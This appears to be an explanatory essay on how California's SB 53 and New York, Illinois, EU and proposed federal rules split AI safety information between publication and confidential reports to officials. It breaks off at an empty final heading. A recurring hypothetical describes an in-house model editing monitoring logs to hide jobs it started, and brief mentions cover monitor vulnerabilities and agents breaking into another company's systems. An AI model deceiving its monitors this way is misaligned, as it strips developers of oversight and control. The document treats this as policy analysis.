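# Public Disclosure and Confidential Government Reporting of AI Safety Information

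## The two audiences for AI safety information

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, monitor their behavior and sometimes find that something has gone wrong. Several governments now require these companies to reveal part of what they learn, and such laws must specify who receives the information. Public disclosure means publishing it. Confidential reporting means giving it to a government body that is either forbidden or not required to publish it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires both, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. These laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing. California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

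### One report, two routes

Suppose a frontier developer uses an unreleased model to write and test code for its next one. An engineer notices that on two consecutive nights the model edited the logs that the company's monitoring software reads, so the software missed several jobs the model had started on company servers. Nobody is hurt, and nobody outside the company notices. After some argument, the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident, which developers must report by law. Most of the events in that legal category involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

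The company writes up the case on California's form, which asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it arose from in-house use. To be thorough, the company also attaches two pages on how the model altered the logs and how the company's engineers fixed the weakness that allowed it.

If the company posts all of it on its website, engineers at rival firms can check whether their own monitors have the same weakness, and journalists can compare the account with the safety commitments the company made in the spring. People with worse motives can use it too. A competitor can learn how far the company has automated its research, and anyone who wants to blind a similar monitor gets a worked example. The company can't retrieve copies people have already made, even if it later corrects the page.

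If the company instead files the report only with the state, it has 15 days to do so under SB 53. The report goes to officials at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) for review, through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and members of the public can both submit reports in confidence. A reporter who asks for the document will be refused, because the law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. Such a public records exemption allows or requires an agency to refuse a citizen's request for a document it holds. CalMatters (2025) reported that the contents go to state legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, although the bill permits Cal OES to share them and does not require it to. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and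 the governor a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits names. A reader of that summary might learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not whose model it was or how it did so.

The company could also do both. The exemption concerns the agency's copy, and the company remains free to publish an account of its own.

### Why outsiders depend on the developer

The imagined case depends entirely on the company's decision to write the report, which is normal for models used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that users report problems with a released model, researchers analyse it, journalists cover it and competitors scrutinise it, all outside its maker's control. None of this happens with a model that only employees use, so regulators have no reliable way of working out which systems exist, what they can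 do or what the company does with them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies must submit protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. They also see the problem in AI as circular, since overseers need information that only oversight could compel companies to provide.

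Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models in-house, which, unlike the public versions, comply with any request. They may also let in-house models read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. SB 53 therefore requires the largest developers to send Cal OES an internal-use summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

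Developers write those summaries too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) calls the general weakness the "edit problem", meaning that the recipient cannot tell whether the holder of information altered it before passing it on. An honest company may also leave out a problem because it doesn't know about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how David Rein of the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have reported beforehand. Such access still depends largely on the companies' goodwill, but it is growing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal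 models for the first assessment of in-house risk to cover several companies.

The dependence is weaker for released models, but it remains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they published. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them. The scores predate SB 53, so they reflect what companies chose to publish without such a law.

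### What, to whom, when and for what use

A lawmaker can decide separately who should get information, which information they should get, when, and what they should be able to do with it. Arguments about "transparency" tend to treat these four choices as one. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) separates them, and uses "structured transparency" for any arrangement that keeps to agreed standards on all four. A secret ballot, for example, makes the count public without revealing how each person voted.

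A company can disclose that a model tampered with its logs without disclosing the two pages on how it did so. Some of that detail may be a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a US federal court's model jury instruction, sets out much the same test. The company's method of dividing research among many copies of its model would qualify if rivals did not know it and the company guarded it. Other details, such as the exact commands that blinded the monitor, pose an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

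Removing such details often makes the rest less believable. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem and illustrate it with a driving licence. A customer proving their age at a bar has to show everything else on the card too, because a birth date cut out of it would convince nobody. Similarly, if the company removes the commands, outside engineers can no longer judge whether its repair works.

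"The public" and "the government" are too broad to describe who receives AI safety information. A company could give the same file to a legislature, an independent evaluator, other developers' security teams or one named official, and each would interpret it differently.

The two audiences can receive the same information at different times. Commands that exploit a flaw in one company's monitor are dangerous while other companies' monitors share the flaw, and much less so once everyone has fixed it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want the people who can fix a specific vulnerability to hear about it first. Delaying public disclosure can also protect commercial plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer tell auditors and regulators immediately how an in-house model is related to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later. If an incident poses an imminent risk of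 death or serious injury, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The choice of **what the recipient may do with the information** gets the least attention, though several of the later disputes depend on it. Whoever receives a document controls that copy, and usually only law or custom limits what they do with it. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. Three terms describe what can happen next when the recipient is a government.

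- *Onward sharing* is the passing of a confidential filing from the agency that received it to other agencies. Cal OES would be doing this if it forwarded the log-tampering report to a federal department.
- *State leverage* is a government's ability to make a company comply with wishes that no law enforces, because of what the government knows and can do. A governor's aide who has read the report might bring it up while asking the company to drop a lawsuit against the state, and the company might oblige.
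- *Regulatory capture* is the bending of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the firms it regulates. A reviewer who hopes to work for the company one day might accept its account of the logs without asking to see them.

One response is to appoint a custodian, a body other than the regulator that holds sensitive safety data and decides, under fixed rules, who sees it. NASA has filled this role for American aviation since 1976. It receives safety reports from pilots and others, removes the identities and analyses the rest. According to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, the regulator asked NASA to do this because people would have been slow to trust a system run by the agency that punishes violations. NASA is part of the federal government, so a custodian can be independent of the regulator without being outside the state. A custodian does not remove the risk of misuse, however. Trask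 and colleagues observe that every overseer is another well-informed party that could abuse what it knows, so someone must oversee it too.

### From full publication to classification

Several arrangements fall between publishing safety information and reporting it confidentially to a government. The table orders them roughly by how many people can read the information.

| Degree | Who can read it | Example |
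|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | The company posts the whole log-tampering report |
| Redacted publication | Anyone, except for the removed parts | Under SB 53 a developer may cut trade secrets or security details from its published safety documents, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can |
| Delayed or aggregated publication | Anyone, but later or only in summary | The company waits until other developers have fixed the same flaw, or an agency releases yearly totals without names |
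| Access for vetted people | Chosen outsiders, on conditions | METR staff examine a company's internal models |
| Agency only | Officials of the receiving agency, and anyone to whom it forwards the file | A developer sends Cal OES its internal-use summary |
| Classified | People with official clearance | Federal agencies run a secret benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities |

The levels are ordered by how many people read the information, not by how much they learn. An evaluator who works directly with a model may learn more than an official who receives a summary of the company's own assessment. The same incident can also be reported at several levels. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general report on in-house models, redacted where necessary, and give evaluators or regulators a fuller private version.

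Another difficulty with vetted access is deciding who does the vetting. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) created the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Under the order's voluntary scheme, developers can give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order has no criteria for choosing them, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* notes.

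Confidential and classified information, the last two rows of the table, are easy to confuse. Information is confidential when someone withholds it because of a rule or a promise, such as a records exemption or a non-disclosure agreement. It is classified when the government withholds it under national security law. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the conditions for classifying information. A federal official with the proper authority must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the federal government must own or control it, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The lowest of the three classification levels is also called "Confidential", but the log-tampering report in Cal OES's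 files is confidential only in the ordinary sense and is not classified.

Classification under the 2009 order has a time limit, while the records exemption in SB 53 has no expiry date. The order also bars officials from using classification to hide violations of law or to spare an organisation embarrassment.

### Where the positions part

Defenders of confidential reporting argue that companies will tell officials things they would never publish, and that officials can act on this information without helping attackers or competitors. Advocates of publication argue that journalists, researchers and ordinary citizens will catch dangers that an agency would miss or keep to itself. Critics of state power object that officials can use confidential filings to pressure companies or make decisions in secret. Others would give sensitive material to custodians outside the state, which would release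 it only under fixed rules.

Few people hold one of these views without exceptions. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often prioritize public disclosure, but they accept disclosing sensitive commercial information only to the government, provided the government can keep it secure.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust the state, but much of it depends on factual questions that evidence could settle. One is whether publicity makes companies report less. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that developers who must publish unflattering findings about their own governance will stop looking for them. If that effect is large, requiring full publication could leave everyone, including officials, with less information.

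One open question is how widely confidential filings are shared. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the state's attorney general send incident reports to the federal government. The concern about government leverage is more serious if these reports regularly reach defence and intelligence agencies than if they stay in Sacramento. Another question is whether secrecy makes regulators easier for firms to capture, or whether firms capture them just as easily in public view. Much also depends on whether legislatures, courts and inspectors general (officials who audit government agencies from within) can do the checking that the public cannot do when reports are confidential. If they can, a confidential report still has critical readers with some power to act on it. Otherwise, the remaining options are to publish more or find a custodian for the information.

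## What current laws publish and what they send only to officials

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 is in force. It took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws, which copy most of it, take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and some basic facts about each model they release. The largest developers must also publish a summary of how they assessed the model's risks. Developers send their incident reports, and their assessments of the risks from using their models in-house, to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

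In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A governor's order cannot amend a statute, so the duties in SB 53 did not change.

### What developers publish under SB 53

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that sets out their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

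California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so New York's text shows what both states make public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten subjects for the framework. They include the thresholds at which a developer treats a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, its use of outside assessors, its plan for responding to incidents, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). The framework must also address the risks of in-house use, including that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days.

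The basic transparency report contains very little about safety. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact the company, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A company that already puts all this in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, doesn't have to write a separate report.

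Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Access given mainly so that someone can evaluate the model doesn't count. A company could therefore use a model in-house for a year without publishing a transparency report on it. Its framework would describe in general terms how it manages the risks of in-house use, but its findings about that particular model would go only to Cal OES.

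Developers may cut material from what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each cut and keep the removed text for five years. Suppose the company in the log-tampering case removes two paragraphs about its monitoring software from its framework. It might replace them with the note "Description of monitoring methods removed to protect cybersecurity." A reader would know that the company has such methods and considers them sensitive, but couldn't tell whether the two paragraphs contained anything an attacker could use.

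Officials usually can't tell either, because developers don't have to file the unredacted version with the state. The main deterrent is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition covers four kinds of event:

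- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

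"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

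Under these thresholds, stealing the weights of the world's most capable model is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would probably not qualify either. Arnold and Llerena call this an exceptionally high bar for a report that takes so little effort to write, and add that governments would presumably want to hear about such dangers before mass harm occurs.

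Only the deception category covers events that have not yet caused harm, and it applies only if all its conditions are met. In the log-tampering case, the model edited records that its developer relied on, and it did so during ordinary work. It is harder to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. A few unmonitored jobs on company servers are so far from causing 50 deaths that another company's lawyers could reasonably have advised that it had nothing to report. Deception is also hard to establish if it depends on what a model intended. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate an event to know whether it must report it, even though the purpose of reporting is to produce that information. They doubt that these laws required OpenAI to report even the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

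### What Cal OES receives

SB 53's reporting rules are in Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority appropriate to the incident within 24 hours, so another agency may learn of it before Cal OES does.

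The form's four items are the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident arose from in-house use. A report on the log-tampering case could therefore fit in a paragraph, and the company's two extra pages were voluntary. The form does not have to cover which model was involved, how the company noticed, how long it took to respond, whether anything similar had happened before or whether any harm is continuing. Arnold and Llerena list most of these among the facts officials would need to judge how worrying an incident was. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, but SB 53 does not require it to.

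Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The clause quoted on Cal OES's reporting page lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency must agree. SB 53 sets no minimum for what an assessment must examine. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind rewards a company for assessing less thoroughly, or not at all.

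### The records exemption and the missing permission

Section 22757.13(f) exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports, internal-use reports, and reports from employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The exemption does not itself forbid Cal OES from releasing them. Cal OES must take all necessary precautions to limit access to internal-use reports to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". SB 53 has no such rule for incident reports.

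Section 22757.13(e) allows Cal OES or the state's attorney general to pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share.

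The legislature probably meant those summaries to stay with Cal OES. It named them in the exemption but left them out of the sharing clause a few lines earlier, and it restricted who may see them. Someone at Cal OES who wanted to share one could argue that the clause permits some sharing without prohibiting any other, and that an official at another agency might be "personnel with a specific need to know". The first interpretation seems stronger because it explains why the legislature listed two kinds of document in the sharing clause and omitted the summaries.

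The omission affects the documents most likely to describe unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of in-house use may well contain the information most relevant to national security, and a state emergency agency can do little with that information on its own. A company worried about where its filings end up would see the same limit as its best protection.

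### What an anonymous yearly report can say

The public gets some information from the confidential channel once a year, through a summary that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, confirms the January due date.

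Anonymity is easy to provide when thousands of people file reports, but much harder when only a handful of companies do. Suppose the law covers five developers, and outsiders consider each equally likely to have had an incident.

Cal OES can write that it reviewed no critical safety incidents. Readers would then know that none of the five companies filed a report that the office reviewed, but not whether nothing happened, the companies failed to notice an incident, or their lawyers decided that what they noticed fell outside the definition.

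With only one incident, the report has nothing to aggregate. If it gives only the number, each of the five companies has a 20% chance of having filed it. The four that didn't file can rule themselves out, so for them the chance is 25% for each of the others. If three companies then tell a journalist that they reported nothing, the public can narrow the candidates to two.

Any useful detail makes the company even easier to identify. The sentence "In one case, a model in internal use deceived its developer in order to evade monitoring" would inform legislators, but anyone who had heard rumours of log tampering at a particular company could guess which company it was. Newspapers may already have reported an incident involving a death or injury, in which case removing the company's name from the report would not hide its identity.

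With three incidents, Cal OES can produce some statistics, for example that all three involved deception and two arose from in-house use. But three incidents can be divided among five companies in 35 ways. In five of these, one company had all three incidents; in 20, two companies were involved; and in ten, three companies had one each. A legislator would want to know how many companies were involved, because one careless company calls for a different response from a fault that several companies share. If Cal OES adds that three companies were involved, each of the five has a 60% chance of being among them. A company that filed one of the reports can work out that each of the other four has a 50% chance.

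Statisticians often withhold small counts. Published US Medicare data, for example, cannot include any count from one to ten. If Cal OES adopted such a rule, it could report almost nothing about these five companies except "none" or "between one and ten". SB 53 sets no minimum count, so the office has to decide how much detail it can give before a reader can guess which company it describes.

New York's law will make it a little easier to guess which developers the California report refers to. It requires large developers to file statements about their ownership, and the state's AI office must publish a list of those that have filed. That list will include most of the developers the report could be referring to.

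### How other laws draw the line

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028.

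The EU's AI Act (2024) has imposed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out in detail how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal system. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and it has not become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

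| Law, and status in December 2026 | What is public | What is confidential | Recipient | Deadline | Records exemption | Permitted sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force | Frameworks; transparency reports | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Cal OES | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Both kinds of filing | Incident reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies |
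| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent; summaries every three months or as agreed | Both kinds of filing, including copies sent to other agencies | Both kinds of filing, to any government entity |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | As in California, plus full audit reports | The state emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | As in New York | Both kinds of filing, full audit reports and auditors' papers | Incident reports, to the same kinds of recipient as in California |
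| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | Summary of training data; summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incident reports | The EU's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets two to 15 days by type of harm | No blanket exemption; officials have a duty of confidentiality | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
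| FRONTIER Act (US), a bill | Frameworks; transparency reports; redacted audit and assessment reports | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; unredacted documents | A new Commerce Department under secretary | As in New York | Assessment reports and supporting material only | State attorneys general who opt in |

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until its lawyers decide that the event qualifies. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the engineer in the log-tampering case told a manager on Monday morning what the model had done, the Illinois report could be due on Thursday, even if the lawyers were still undecided. New York's deadline runs either from when the developer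 could form that reasonable belief or from when it determines that an incident has occurred, and the law doesn't specify which applies when the two differ.

New York gives its officials the most discretion. They may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government entities, and they "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while officials in California and Illinois must. They can also write rules that add to what companies report or publish, so more information could become public without a new statute. The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. New York's drafters seem to have followed the order of California's law, where the equivalent reference is correct.

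Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes, so someone outside the company will be able to check the redactions. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials can also request the report, but SB 315 entitles them only to the redacted version. It still exempts unredacted copies from the state's freedom of information law, in case officials obtain any.

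New York will also issue yearly reports starting in 2028, and Illinois will start by January 2029. These reports can recommend changes to the law and include anything else the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety, so they could be useful even in a year with only one incident.

### The European approach

EU law requires companies to report more to officials and publish less. Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

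In Europe, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, whereas California's definition covers a single death only if it results from tampering with a model's weights or a loss of control. The log-tampering case, however, would probably not qualify in Europe because it caused none of these harms.

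Companies that sign the Code have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be brief, but the company must update it at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then the company should have told the AI Office which model was involved, the chain of events, how it responded and the root cause, which is far more than the four items California requires.

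Signatories also give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The American state laws have no such condition, so the same company may have to publish a safety framework in California but only a summary, or nothing, in Europe.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets, and to request only the data they strictly need. Citizens can still request documents under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission may refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so requesters there cannot ask for this weighing of interests. Article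 78(5) also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest such exchanges could one day bring European incident reports to Washington.

### Federal reporting, past and proposed

The United States briefly had a federal reporting channel that was entirely confidential. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the threshold California later adopted. The reports were to cover training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry. The department proposed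 quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Since then, the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, including the model access scheme in Executive Order 14409.

The FRONTIER Act would restore mandatory reporting to the government and also require publication. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the Act began as part of a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The June draft of that proposal gave developers 15 days to report incidents and left out deception by models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill shortened the deadline to 72 hours and added deception as a category.

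The federal proposal would also require reports of stolen model weights and loss of control even when no one is injured, which California's law does not. Officials could add questions to the incident form by regulation.

Several clauses would give the government more information than the public, or give it sooner. A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could delay publishing its transparency report until a more open release, provided it sent the report to the department immediately. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. The department would receive the full assessment,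 and the public would receive a redacted version. If a federal or state attorney general thought the redactions were too broad, the department would have to review them within 30 days.

The bill protects some confidential filings better than others. It expressly exempts the assessment reports and their supporting material from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but has no such clause for incident reports or internal-use summaries. Developers would submit these two kinds of filing in confidence, and only staff with a specific need to know could see them. If a journalist requested one, the department would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company might reasonably prefer California's rule, because the department would have to defend its use of those exemptions in court if the journalist sued.

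The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. The word "new" makes it unclear whether existing state laws would be affected, but the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California's SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with equally strict federal incident rules in place of its own, even if those rules don't require any reports to California. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send it a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities.

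On that reading, Cal OES would no longer receive mandatory reports. California's attorney general could still opt in to receive the federal filings, including the internal-use summaries that SB 53 does not expressly allow Cal OES to share.

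## The case for reporting to government in confidence

California, New York and Illinois all decided that the public should not see developers' incident reports. The fullest defence of such a choice, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), predates all three laws. It proposes that developers send different information about their models to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a company builds and deploys its models, including its training data, its computing power and its plans for upcoming training runs. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contributed their own reports, but not to the general public. Three of the ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry.

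The position rests on three arguments:

1. Some of what a safety report contains is valuable only while competitors don't have it. Publication hands it to them, whereas officials can read it without passing it on. Such material should therefore go to the government alone.
2. Some safety findings would help people who want to do harm, and nobody can publish a finding to everyone except them. Such findings should therefore go only to people who need them and can protect them.
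3. Some warnings call for action that only a state can take, such as ordering agencies to repair their systems. Officials can act in time only if they hear the whole warning early. Developers should therefore report to the state, whether or not they also publish.

The arguments about competitors and attackers are reasons not to publish, but a company could follow them by telling no one, including the government. The argument about state action is a reason to tell the government, but it doesn't rule out telling everyone else too. Justifying confidential reporting of a particular fact therefore requires the argument about state action and at least one of the others, and both have to apply to that fact.

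### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is an unusual kind of property because it exists only while it stays secret. An owner who reveals it to people with no duty to protect it loses the right, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). That case is still the main American authority on whether a government can publish safety information that a company has given it.

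Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978, Congress opened most such data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The trial judge agreed, apparently believing that the EPA's approval of a product gave people all the assurance they needed. In its purest form, the case for confidential reporting rests on this view that government experts can read the data and everyone else can rely on their decision.

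The Supreme Court held instead that Congress, not the courts, decides how much disclosure the public needs to be confident that a product is safe. It accepted that trade secrets are property, but held that whether publishing them was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

- Before 22 October 1972, pesticide law promised no secrecy for such data, so publishing it would take nothing from Monsanto.
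- From then until 30 September 1978, companies could mark material as a trade secret and the law barred the EPA from releasing it. Publishing that material could be a taking.
- After that, the law announced in advance that the EPA could publish. Monsanto submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was compensation, not a court order to stop publication. The Court also held that if published data reveal a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret", because it comes from customers valuing the product less, not from a rival gaining the company's knowledge.

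In the log-tampering case, then, the company would have no trade secret claim for the loss of customers who left because they learned that its model had deceived it. It might have a claim if the state published the company's method of dividing research among many copies of the model.

A legislature that wanted to publish AI incident reports would find it easier to open future filings than past ones. A company that had already filed under SB 53 could argue that the law's records exemption was a promise like the one Congress made in 1972. California could answer that the exemption doesn't forbid release. The company could also make an argument that Monsanto couldn't, because pesticide makers gave up their data in exchange for a licence to sell and SB 53 grants no licence. In 2002, a federal appeals court read the *Monsanto* decision narrowly when it sided with Philip Morris against a Massachusetts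 law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. But *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) notes that the Supreme Court was still citing *Monsanto* as good law in 2019.

### What counts as confidential

*Monsanto* settles when a government must compensate a company for publishing its information. The US Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) concerns when a federal agency may refuse a request for a document. The Freedom of Information Act exempts "confidential" commercial information but doesn't define "confidential".

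Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps each year. The department refused to tell it. Since 1974, many federal courts had let the government withhold information that a company had to submit only if there was proof that releasing it would cause the company "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. After a two-day trial, the judge found that rivals could make some use of the figures but that the harm would not be substantial, and ordered their release.

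The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the competitive harm test is not in the statute. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information stays confidential without that assurance. The exemption allows an agency to withhold a document but does not require it to.

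This helps any company that files a safety report with a federal agency. Under the old test, a frontier developer would have had to show what rivals could gain from reading about its model's misbehavior. Now it can begin by showing that it normally keeps such information private. Because the test depends on the company's own practice, one that always withholds its incident reports has a better claim than a competitor that sometimes publishes similar ones. Congress had partly offset this in 2016 by amending the Act to require that agencies reasonably foresee harm from a release before they use most of the exemptions.

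### Overclaiming and the crash reports

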